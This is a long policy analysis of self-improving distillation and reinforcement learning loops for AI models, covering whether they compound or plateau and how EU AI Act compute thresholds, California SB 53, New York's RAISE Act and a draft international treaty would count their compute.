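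A loop with a ceiling can still improve a model a great deal. The original model solved 69 per cent of the new problems within 256 attempts, while the trained one solved 28 per cent on a single attempt. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and all left a gap of more than 40 points between these two rates. A method that closed the gap would raise the first-attempt success rate to nearly seven times the original model's, even if the model never learned to solve anything new.

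To check whether the original models were guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems that the models had solved, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. In a set of school-level word problems, the original model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing also can't easily explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

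These experiments used models of at most 32 billion weights, without tools or repeated interaction with an environment. Yue and colleagues suggest that such interaction may be one way past the ceiling, and they leave open whether much longer training would help. They also found that distillation from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, raised pass@k at every number of attempts they tested. The ceiling therefore applies to models that learn from their own answers, as in the small and search-heavy loops, but not to the outside-teacher loop, where the limit depends on the teacher.

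### The state of the dispute in 2026

Some researchers reply that the training was too short. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025, cited in Zhang, Lu and colleagues, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 2026) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what models can solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites work in which pass@k rose substantially after training. It proposes that this happens because training makes the model better at simple steps it can already do, which lets it complete long chains of reasoning that it could not complete before.

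Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 20 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 3,125 attempts and has an 8 per cent chance of solving it within 256 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 80 per cent, the model solves the whole problem about one time in three. Whether that is a new ability or just more frequent success is partly a matter of definition. Yue and colleagues concede that even random text would contain a solution after enough attempts, so they limit their claim to a practical number of attempts.

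*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that the standard method gets stuck on problems where none of the model's attempts is correct. It argues that the model first needs some outside structure, and proposes a curriculum to provide it. Hints and scaffolds can also provide structure, so an agent loop may have more to learn from than Yue and colleagues' models had.

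Zhang and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the question was still debated, and their results offer some support for both sides. Reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-weight model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.3 to 19.8 per cent. The trained model still led the original by 8.6 percentage points at 64 attempts, but the lead shrank to 4.6 points at 128 and disappeared at 256, where both models solved about 61 per cent of the problems.

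They then combined the two models. The original model wrote each answer, but where the trained model's first choice of token differed from its own, at about 4 per cent of tokens, the combination used the trained model's choice. The combination scored 19.0 per cent at one attempt, almost as much as the trained model, and 67.5 per cent at 256 attempts, about 6 points more than the trained model. It also kept more of the original model's variety. In 16 answers to the same problem, the original began in almost 16 different ways, the combination in about 10 and the trained model in about 3.

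The trained model had therefore learned choices that were useful beyond its own narrow range of answers. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that these choices were new to the original model, and the combination's lead over the original at 256 attempts could be due to chance. If the result holds for agents, a developer might gain more from later rounds by generating runs with the combination, though running two models at once takes more compute.

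These experiments all used models far smaller than those of the leading companies. Epoch AI says that reinforcement learning does let larger models do new tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't have done before with any amount of inference. It gives no pass@k figures for this.

A regulator does not need to wait for the dispute to end, because a model that succeeds a third of the time may be dangerous wherever the ability came from, while one that succeeds once in 3,000 attempts is of little use to someone who can't check each result. The dispute matters more for predicting later rounds, since a loop that only makes existing successes more frequent will eventually make them all frequent and stop improving the model.

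### How far extra inference can take each round

The amplification step may have a ceiling too. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) uses public benchmark results to examine both this limit and Ord's loop. The paper came out of a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The paper does not necessarily represent the institute's views.

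Ruiloba Portilla finds that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can match a larger one by using about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude). The estimate comes from one score on one set of science questions. The token counts given for that score, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only 14 (1.2 orders of magnitude). Both figures fall within an earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude. Ord's rule of thumb, that ten times more inference is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude more pre-training, also gives 1.4.

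Ord and Ruiloba Portilla differ on how far inference can substitute for training compute. Ord's example multiplied inference by 10,000. In every half-year of model releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off after some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. This slightly weakens Ord's worry about deployed models. For a distillation loop, it suggests that there is a limit to how far each round can raise the teacher above the student, however much inference the developer uses.

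That limit has risen over time. Newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks they can use more tokens before their scores level off. Ord's third premise predicts this, but better pre-training would also produce it, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Ruiloba Portilla considers the loop itself harder to dismiss, because producing the runs is getting cheaper. The cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad set of benchmarks, fell by a median factor of 73 a year. This figure is very uncertain. An average weighted toward the more precise trends gives a factor of about 32,000 a year, or 27 without one outlying score level. Part of the fall comes from smaller models, which need fewer operations per token, so more rounds fit under a limit in FLOP.

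Falling costs show only that developers could run the loop. Ruiloba Portilla says that public data can't directly show whether any laboratory is repeating amplification and distillation. Ruiloba Portilla also measured only how scores change as a single benchmark run uses more tokens, and left repeated sampling with filtering to future work. The plateau Ruiloba Portilla found may therefore not apply to most of the loops described so far.

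### The price of learning and the price of use

Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. According to Epoch AI, he compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME problems, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, reinforcement learning compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute. If this is combined with Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate, ten times more pre-training compute is equivalent to about 25 times more for inference or about 630 times more for reinforcement learning.

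The early increases added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of it. For a developer whose reinforcement learning takes 10 per cent as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase would nearly double the total, and the one after that would multiply it by another 5.5. If Ord is right, a loop that depended on reinforcement learning for large, continuing gains would eventually use enough compute to cross a threshold, provided the rule counted post-training. Ord cites xAI's Grok 4 as inconclusive support, since it used roughly 10²⁶ FLOP for post-training and did not seem to improve much as a result.

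Epoch AI doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, and Ord had few data points to work with. In one smaller experiment, a better algorithm more than doubled the improvement from each tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it used such a small part of the total compute.

Ord and Epoch AI also disagree about how long a new ability stays expensive to use. Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by letting a model make productive use of longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed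 about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

That is much slower than Ruiloba Portilla's median of 73-fold, so the rate of the fall is not well supported, though the fall itself is. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate it, because small distilled models do unusually well on them and seem more brittle elsewhere. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, though much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models.

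Epoch AI lists distillation from frontier models as one cause of falling costs, so a regulator who sees small models quickly catching up with last year's best should not conclude that a self-improving loop is at work.

Rising bills are just as hard to interpret. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that models now use more compute partly because they complete larger tasks. It also estimates that frontier models do tasks at the limit of their METR time horizon for about 3 per cent of what a person would cost. That share has not risen as models have improved.

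### Telling compounding from a plateau

To find out whether a particular loop is compounding, a reader needs results from several rounds, on tasks that the model never trained on, with the same scaffold and the same amount of inference each time. The most informative measurements are:

- **The score with the scaffold after each round.** In the table at the start of this section, it rises by 6 points, then 3, then 1.5. Steady or growing steps would support Ord's third premise. The score without the scaffold can keep rising for several rounds while the model catches up with its teacher, so it is a poor guide.
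- **Pass@k, at the number of attempts the developer uses to generate runs.** If it stays flat or falls while pass@1 rises, the loop is using up its supply of rare successes. The developer should also list which tasks the model has gained and lost, because an unchanged average can hide both.
- **The generation compute per newly solved task.** If this grows quickly from round to round, the loop will become unaffordable or exceed a compute limit before it stops improving.
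- **A single large round for comparison.** The developer lets the original model generate as many runs as all the rounds produced together, and trains one model on the successes. If that model does as well as the product of the loop, repeating the rounds added nothing.

Small benchmarks can't settle whether later rounds still add capability. With independent runs, a benchmark needs about 2,100 tasks before a rise from 56 to 59 per cent exceeds the usual margin of error, and many agent benchmarks have only a few hundred. Scores also level off near 100 per cent, even if the model is still improving. New, harder tasks avoid this, as does a measure with no upper limit, such as the time horizon.

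The developer must also keep a record of outside help. If a stronger model rewrites the hints between rounds, or engineers improve the scaffold, the scores may keep rising even though the model would have stopped improving on its own.

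## Applying EU and US state law to the loop

Whether a distillation loop creates new legal duties depends more on who runs it and where the agent trajectories come from than on how much it improves the model. The EU counts most of the compute when the company that trained the model runs the loop, but very little when another company does. California and New York set compute thresholds ten times as high as the EU's.

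### The EU's two thresholds

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently. Their developers, which the Act calls providers, must keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

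The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which treat a model above that amount as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose the figure because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. But a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose however much compute it took, and the provider of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP may try to prove that it is less capable than the most advanced models.

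The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. The changes listed in *EU AI Act News* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, include postponing duties on high-risk uses of AI and banning apps that create intimate images of people without their consent. None of the listed changes affects the compute thresholds. Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, but the European Commission dates them 18 July 2025 on its web page, and the Swedish version of that page still offered the 2025 text in late August 2026.

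### Which agent runs the Commission counts

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a provider adds up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For models without systemic risk, the provider counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the weights. Generation compute can therefore push a model over the higher threshold but not the lower one.

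The broader definition follows recital 111, a passage in the Act's preamble that lists synthetic data generation alongside pre-training and fine-tuning. Synthetic data are data that a model produced, including agent trajectories. The Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the 10.

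| Compute used for | Counted towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Updating the weights | Yes |
| Generating private data for training | Yes |
| Generating samples that the filter rejects | Yes |
| Generating data that anyone can access | No |
| Experiments in generating data that fail and whose results are discarded | No |
| Training the teacher | No |
| Training a model that scores outputs | No |
| Testing the model without improving it | No |

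In the search-heavy loop, all 64 attempts at each task count, so the developer must add 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to the model's total instead of the 7.2 × 10²¹ used for the update. This applies whether the developer runs the loop before or after releasing the model, because the Commission regards everything a provider does to a model after pre-training as part of the same model's life. The Commission also expects a provider below the threshold to keep monitoring the total.

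Two lines of the table can apply to the same failed run. If an agent fails to fix a bug 63 times and then succeeds, the failures count as rejected samples. If the developer tries the method on a new kind of task, gets nothing useful and drops the project, the failures look more like a failed experiment, which doesn't count. Tasks that the agent never solved in an otherwise successful loop fall between these cases. The attempts at them produced no training data, but the developer could not have known in advance which tasks the agent would fail to solve.

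The Commission exempts public data from the compute count because synthetic data on the internet may be indistinguishable from everything else there. But the exemption doesn't exclude a developer's own data. Read literally, it would let a developer generate a trillion tokens of agent runs, publish them, train on them and leave the generation compute out of the total. The Commission could object that the developer knows where the data came from, and that the general rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Publishing the runs would also give them to competitors, which is probably a stronger deterrent.

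The Commission does not mention bought data. Its criterion is whether the data are publicly accessible, so a private collection of runs would seem to count whoever generated it, including the attempts that the seller discarded. The buyer in the outside-teacher loop may not know how many attempts were discarded, but its estimate need not be exact, because a provider may use any estimation method that it believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. The bound given earlier for a teacher with 400 billion active parameters was about 10²¹ FLOP. If the student was pre-trained on as much text as DeepSeek-V3, that is 0.03 per cent of the student's total compute, so even a tenfold mistake would hardly change the total.

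A larger uncertainty is how to count the compute of agents that reread their history without caching. Generation in the search-heavy loop would then take 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which could push the developer's model past 10²⁵ FLOP in a single round. The Commission counts the forward passes that generate the data, which would include the rereading. But it exempts recomputing activations, the intermediate results of a calculation, to save memory. That exemption probably refers to a common training technique, though a developer who had turned caching off to save memory might try to rely on it.

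### What a distilled model inherits

DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) advises that, under the guidelines, anyone who distils a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP must count the FLOP used to create the original toward the distilled model's training compute. The annex to the guidelines contradicts this for the 10²⁵ threshold, because it exempts the compute used to train the original.

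If a developer starts from existing weights, the compute that produced them counts toward the new model's total. In the small and search-heavy loops, that means all the original pre-training, counted once. In the outside-teacher loop, the student has its own weights and learns only from the teacher's text, so its total includes its own pre-training, the update and, if the runs are private, the compute that generated them. The teacher's pre-training does not count, even if it took 10²⁶ FLOP.

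DLA Piper's reading is more accurate when one company owns both models. The Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and it treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. A provider that distils its own systemic-risk model into a smaller one may therefore have the same duties for the smaller one. This would follow from the definition of a model, so nobody would need to add the teacher's compute to the student's.

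### The one-third test for modified models

A company that modifies a model someone else trained becomes the provider of the modified model, in the Commission's view, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it did, and the original model has systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties. If the original model does not have systemic risk, the company mainly has to document its own changes and the data it used.

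None of the worked loops comes close to the amount of compute the test allows. If their starting models were pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek-V3 was, the 32-billion-parameter model in the small loop took 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the update uses 0.002 per cent of that. In the search-heavy loop, the update uses 0.2 per cent of the starting model's compute. The compute used to generate trajectories does not count here, because the starting models are below the systemic-risk threshold and the narrower definition applies. Even if the original were an open model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP, so that generation did count, the search-heavy loop would use less than 5 per cent of the amount allowed.

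The test gives very different results for the same training depending on who does it. The model in the first section was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If its developer repeats the search-heavy loop on private runs, the total passes 10²⁵ FLOP in the seventh round and the developer must notify the Commission. If another company downloads the weights and does the same training, it can use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on updates before it becomes a provider under the test, which would take 417 rounds. Until then, the modified model has no provider of its own.

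If the newcomer does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the allowance drops to a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for a model without systemic risk. The search-heavy loop would exceed this in its fifth round, assuming that the compute for updates is added up across rounds. Developers of open models often publish the number of parameters and training tokens, and a newcomer who has both can estimate the compute and use the larger allowance.

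The Commission chose a relative test because the same training data require more compute on a larger model, and it did not want to discourage people from modifying small models. It expects that a modification using a third of the original compute will change the model significantly. The evidence on fine-tuning suggests that some smaller modifications also matter. For example, WebGPT's thirteenfold compute-equivalent gain came from fine-tuning that used far less than a third of the original compute. DLA Piper reports seeing institutions quickly change what open models could do by fine-tuning them with modest data and compute.

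In principle, the one-third figure is only an indication, and a developer whose smaller modification significantly changed a model could still become a provider. Developers have little reason to expect this, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third test as the specific condition for becoming a provider and says most fine-tuning will not meet it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, had already listed fine-tuning and knowledge distillation among the gaps in compute thresholds. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that these techniques may quickly make FLOP a poor proxy for risk.

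A company can also run a loop through the original developer's fine-tuning service without holding the weights. Who counts as the modifier then depends on the circumstances, and the Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk group even if the model's training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. It may do this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel, if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

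This power partly addresses the concern about distillation, because the Commission could still use it on a model that became dangerous through a low-compute loop. However, a provider below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission that its model has improved, so the Commission would have to learn of the improvement from published scores, the panel or its own tests.

The standard for designation also moves, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time. Most of the students in the experiments described earlier were catching up with larger models that already existed. A small model that gained last year's best abilities through a loop might not be designated, even if those abilities had been enough to put last year's models in the systemic-risk group.

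### A different count in the Joint Research Centre study

The study that Erben and colleagues wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, reaches a different answer on generated data. It does not represent the Commission's position. To decide whether some computation counts, Erben and colleagues propose two questions:

1. Does it directly update the final model's weights?
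2. Does it create inputs for training that are specific to this model and depend on its current state?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. AlphaGo Zero's self-play counts under the second, because the program chose positions using its current policy, and those positions would be much less useful for training a different network. Erben and colleagues exclude the computation used to generate synthetic data that any developer could reuse, because they see this as similar to preparing an ordinary dataset. They acknowledge that recital 111 supports counting it.

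A coding agent's run fits both descriptions. Suppose the bug-fixing model, after one round of training, repairs a bug on its fourth attempt and the developer trains it on the record. The run resembles self-play because it depends on the model's current state, since an earlier version might have failed and a later one might not need four attempts. But the record is also reusable data, a text file that would help other models, as when Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small student on runs by Kimi K2.5.

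The study's examples don't settle whether the compute used to generate trajectories counts. Erben and colleagues count reinforcement learning in which a model's outputs determine its later training data. But they classify the answers Tülu 405B learned from as reusable, including those it wrote itself. A developer who updates the weights after every batch of runs would therefore count the compute used to generate them, while one who saves the same runs and fine-tunes on them a day later could argue that it is exempt. This difference changes the count by a factor of 22 in the search-heavy loop, and it is hard to defend because the two procedures can change the weights in the same direction.

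| Agent run | Commission's guidelines | Joint Research Centre study |
|---|---|---|
| Generated and used at once in reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generated by the same model, saved, then used for fine-tuning | Counts if private | Arguable |
| Bought from another developer | Seems to count if private | Does not count if reusable |
| Downloaded from a public collection | Does not count | Does not count if reusable |

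Erben and colleagues would also exempt operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of total compute from detailed tracking, unless the regulator asked for it. They derive this figure from the gap between hardware-based and parameter-based estimates, which differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. The geometric mean of the two estimates differs from each by a factor of about 1.18, which they round up to 20 per cent.

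For a single loop, this exemption can matter more than the two questions. The whole search-heavy loop, including generation, makes up about 4 per cent of its model's total, so its developer would not have to track it. Near the threshold, the exemption could hide the fact that a model has crossed it. A developer with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of declared training could run the loop 13 times, reach a true total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ and still be within the 20 per cent. Erben and colleagues accept errors of this size because they think of thresholds in factors of ten, and they rely on the regulator to ask for details when a technique looks risky.

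They have a good reason for excluding reusable data, since a rule should not favour a company that buys synthetic data over one that makes its own. The Commission's wording avoids this problem for private data, at least in theory, but creates another by treating private and public data differently.

### The industry objection

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission to the Commission's 2025 consultation, asks the Commission to drop the requirement to track compute used for synthetic data. The copy in the German parliament's lobby register is unsigned. Its requests on behalf of "proprietary platform services" suggest that it came from a company that hosts other developers' models, but several large firms do that.

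The submission argues that the compute used to generate data has no direct connection to the data that end up in a pre-training run. Developers rarely use an entire synthetic dataset, and the submission calls it technically infeasible to work out how much compute produced the part they used.

This objection is reasonable for pre-training data, which a company may assemble over years from many sources and models. It is weaker for a distillation loop. The developer generates the runs for one purpose, knows which model produced them and can count the tokens, which is enough to estimate the generation compute. The developer also does not need to separate out the samples it trained on, because the Commission counts rejected ones too. Estimating the compute is still difficult if the developer bought the runs or kept no record of failures. The Commission kept the requirement in its final guidelines.

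Another request in the same submission was more successful. Under the draft, a company that modified a model could become a systemic-risk provider if its compute plus the original model's exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. The submission argued that a small company might cross that threshold with a trivial change, skip a safety improvement to stay below it, or not know how much compute the original had used. In the final guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model must first meet the one-third test, which creates the gap between the seventh round and the 417th.

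### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

The compute used for the update in each worked loop therefore counts. It is less clear whether the compute used to generate the runs counts, because California's statute does not mention synthetic data. In reinforcement learning, producing the runs is part of the training procedure, so a regulator could reasonably include it. For fine-tuning on saved runs, a developer could argue that generating the data was a separate activity. The Joint Research Centre study leaves the same question open.

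SB 53 applies to developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A newcomer who fine-tunes an open model is outside the law unless its own training passes that threshold, however capable the result. A covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model, so a loop can trigger this duty even though it adds almost nothing to the compute count. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

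New York's legislature passed a broader definition in the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute, as well as any model made from one of them by "knowledge distillation" if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

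This clause would have missed all three worked loops. In the small and search-heavy loops, the teacher and student are the same model, so the teacher is no larger than the student. The outside-teacher loop fits the definition better if the teacher is a frontier model, but its update would cost about $40 at the hardware price that Heim and Koessler assume. Pre-training the student on 14.8 trillion tokens would add only about $2 million. The bill also applied only to developers who had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so a newcomer would have been exempt.

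Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. Whether the amendments kept the distillation clause doesn't affect the worked loops, but it could matter to a large developer that spends more than $5 million distilling a frontier model. That developer would need to check the definition in the amended act.

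The outcome under Illinois' SB 315 is unconfirmed. It again depends on how high the threshold is, whether the count includes generating training data, and whether someone who modifies another company's model counts as its developer. If the bill uses California's definitions, the outcome for the loops will be the same as under California law.

### The three loops under each law

In the table, a covered developer is one the law already regulates and whose own starting model exceeds the threshold. That model might be larger than those in the worked loops, which would raise the compute but not change the outcome. The newcomer starts from an open model pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The New York column uses the June 2025 text.

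| Loop and who runs it | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loop, covered developer | Duties continue; generation and update both count | Duties continue; the update counts, generation is unclear | Duties continue |
| Small loop, newcomer | No provider duties; update is 0.002% of original compute | Not covered | Not covered |
| Search-heavy loop, covered developer | Duties continue; generation counts unless the runs are public | Duties continue; the update counts, generation is unclear | Duties continue |
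| Search-heavy loop, newcomer | No provider duties; update is 0.2% of original compute | Not covered | Not covered |
| Outside-teacher loop, covered developer | Duties continue; generation seems to count if the runs are private | Duties continue; the update counts, generation is unclear | Duties continue |
| Outside-teacher loop, newcomer | No provider duties; update is 0.002% of original compute | Not covered | Not covered |

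The counting rules can decide the outcome for a developer whose own model is just below a threshold. They hardly matter for a covered developer, whose model is already over the limit, or for a newcomer, because the update is so small. For the model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the public-data exemption would postpone the EU's systemic-risk duties from the seventh round of the search-heavy loop to the 139th. A California developer whose model was trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cross that state's threshold in the 63rd round if the compute used for generation counts, and in the 1,389th if it does not.

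## Applying a treaty cap on training compute to the loop

EU and US state laws mostly attach duties to large training runs. Under a treaty that banned such runs, the method of counting compute could decide whether a distillation loop is legal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft of such a treaty in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt could last for decades. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for it, and they call the draft's numbers guesses that need further study.

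### The limits and the reasons for them

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval in advance, and inspectors may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

A new Coalition Technical Body would administer these limits and could grant exemptions, such as for medical technology. A developer who needed approval would have to show the body the training code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the US and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the facility.

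Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* starts from the same uncertainty. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with current algorithms, with some room for the algorithms to improve. The limit is low by current standards, since training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute.

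The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. A treaty can't stop people from running those models, but it might stop them from making large modifications. The draft therefore treats any further training of an older model as post-training. Article IV, which sets the limits, also applies the 10²³ FLOP cap to post-training of new models, but Scher and colleagues mention only older models when they explain the cap.

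The starting model in the search-heavy loop took about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train if its developer used 14.8 trillion tokens, as in the earlier examples. Without an exemption, such a model would have to predate the treaty. Its owner could keep running it and post-train it with up to 10²³ FLOP, about 3 per cent of the original compute.

The reason for the lowest limit is less convincing for a loop. Scher and colleagues point out that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed innocuous, but those were small models trained from scratch. A developer who adds 10²² FLOP of training to a model already trained with 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP starts with all the abilities of the larger model. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of V3 to make R1, at about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, would have needed no approval.

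### Whether generating the runs counts as training

The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and its examples include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and iterative self-play. Self-play is the best argument for counting the compute used for generation. Almost all of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into choosing moves, so a count without generation would omit most of the compute in a process that the definition expressly includes. An agent loop that automatically generates trajectories, trains on them and starts again works the same way.

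The argument is weaker when the developer saves the runs and trains on them later. Generating the runs does not itself optimize any parameters, and the treaty lets companies keep running existing models for customers. It would be odd if a month of ordinary service counted as training because the company later fine-tuned a model on the transcripts. The developer's intention could distinguish ordinary service from runs generated for training, but the definition does not mention intention, and inspectors would struggle to prove it.

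Another definition in the draft covers "methods used to create frontier models". It lists data generation and excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. The definition classifies methods but does not cover how to count their compute, although its inclusion of data generation seems to support counting the compute used for generation. The other articles don't use the phrase. The Technical Body would most likely use the definition to help decide which techniques it may restrict.

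Whether the draft allows the search-heavy loop depends on whether generation counts as training compute. The update alone takes 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which needs no approval. Including generation brings the total to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which the draft bans. One round of the small loop takes 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, so it would need no approval either way.

### Whether successive rounds count as one run

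The limits apply to each training run, and the draft has no clause that adds up compute across runs. The EU, by contrast, counts the cumulative compute used to train each model. The next table shows the outcome for the search-heavy loop under each combination of readings.

| | Each round is a separate run | All rounds are one run |
|---|---|---|
| **Updates only** | No round needs approval | Needs approval from the 2nd round, banned from the 14th |
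| **Generation and updates** | Banned in the first round, unless the developer divides it | Banned in the first round |

If the treaty counts each training run separately, including generation compute achieves little, because the developer can divide the work. The developer could split the 300,000 tasks into 17 batches, and for each batch generate trajectories and train on the successes before starting the next. Each batch would take about 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP with generation included, so none would need approval. Adding the rounds together is therefore the more important rule. It would eventually stop the search-heavy loop even if generation didn't count. A small loop could still continue for a long time, because it would reach the ban only in its 745th round with generation included.

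The draft's definition of a training run gives some support for adding together the compute used in separate rounds. It treats self-play and curriculum training each as a single process, though both consist of many rounds, so an automated loop with a fixed plan would probably also count as one run. That argument is harder to make when a developer finishes a round, releases the model and starts another round months later, or restarts every round from the original weights, as in STaR.

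Article V of the draft forbids countries to split up a chip cluster to keep it below the size that requires monitoring. The draft has no similar rule for training runs, which looks like an oversight, and the Technical Body could propose a new definition to correct it. In an emergency, its director could also change the compute thresholds with immediate effect for 30 days.

### The list of approved techniques and the limits on research

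Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist that the Technical Body maintains. Inspectors would check the training code against the list, partly because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. But training on an agent's successful runs uses ordinary fine-tuning code. If the list allows fine-tuning, inspectors could recognise the loop only from the data, and the files may not show how many attempts the developer discarded. The Technical Body could ask for those records or restrict ways of generating data. None of this would apply to the search-heavy loop if only its update counted towards the threshold, because the update uses less than 10²² FLOP.

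Article VIII applies no matter how little compute the research uses. It restricts research that would greatly improve the training of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs. It also restricts training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". The Technical Body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring.

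These rules could stop a team from developing a much better loop, but they are less suited to stopping it from running a known one. STaR has been public since 2022, and a developer who applies it to new coding tasks is arguably not doing research. The clause about evasion is also hard to apply, since developers have ordinary reasons to keep updates small, such as cost. Article VIII exempts research on specific applications that does not advance general abilities, but it is unclear whether work on coding agents qualifies. Coding agents are specialised products, but better ones might help automate AI research, which Scher and colleagues regard as especially dangerous.

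Enforcement would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and records of where researchers work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough that governments could follow many of them. They concede that a small project might involve only a few people and common hardware. A loop built from published methods could be such a project.

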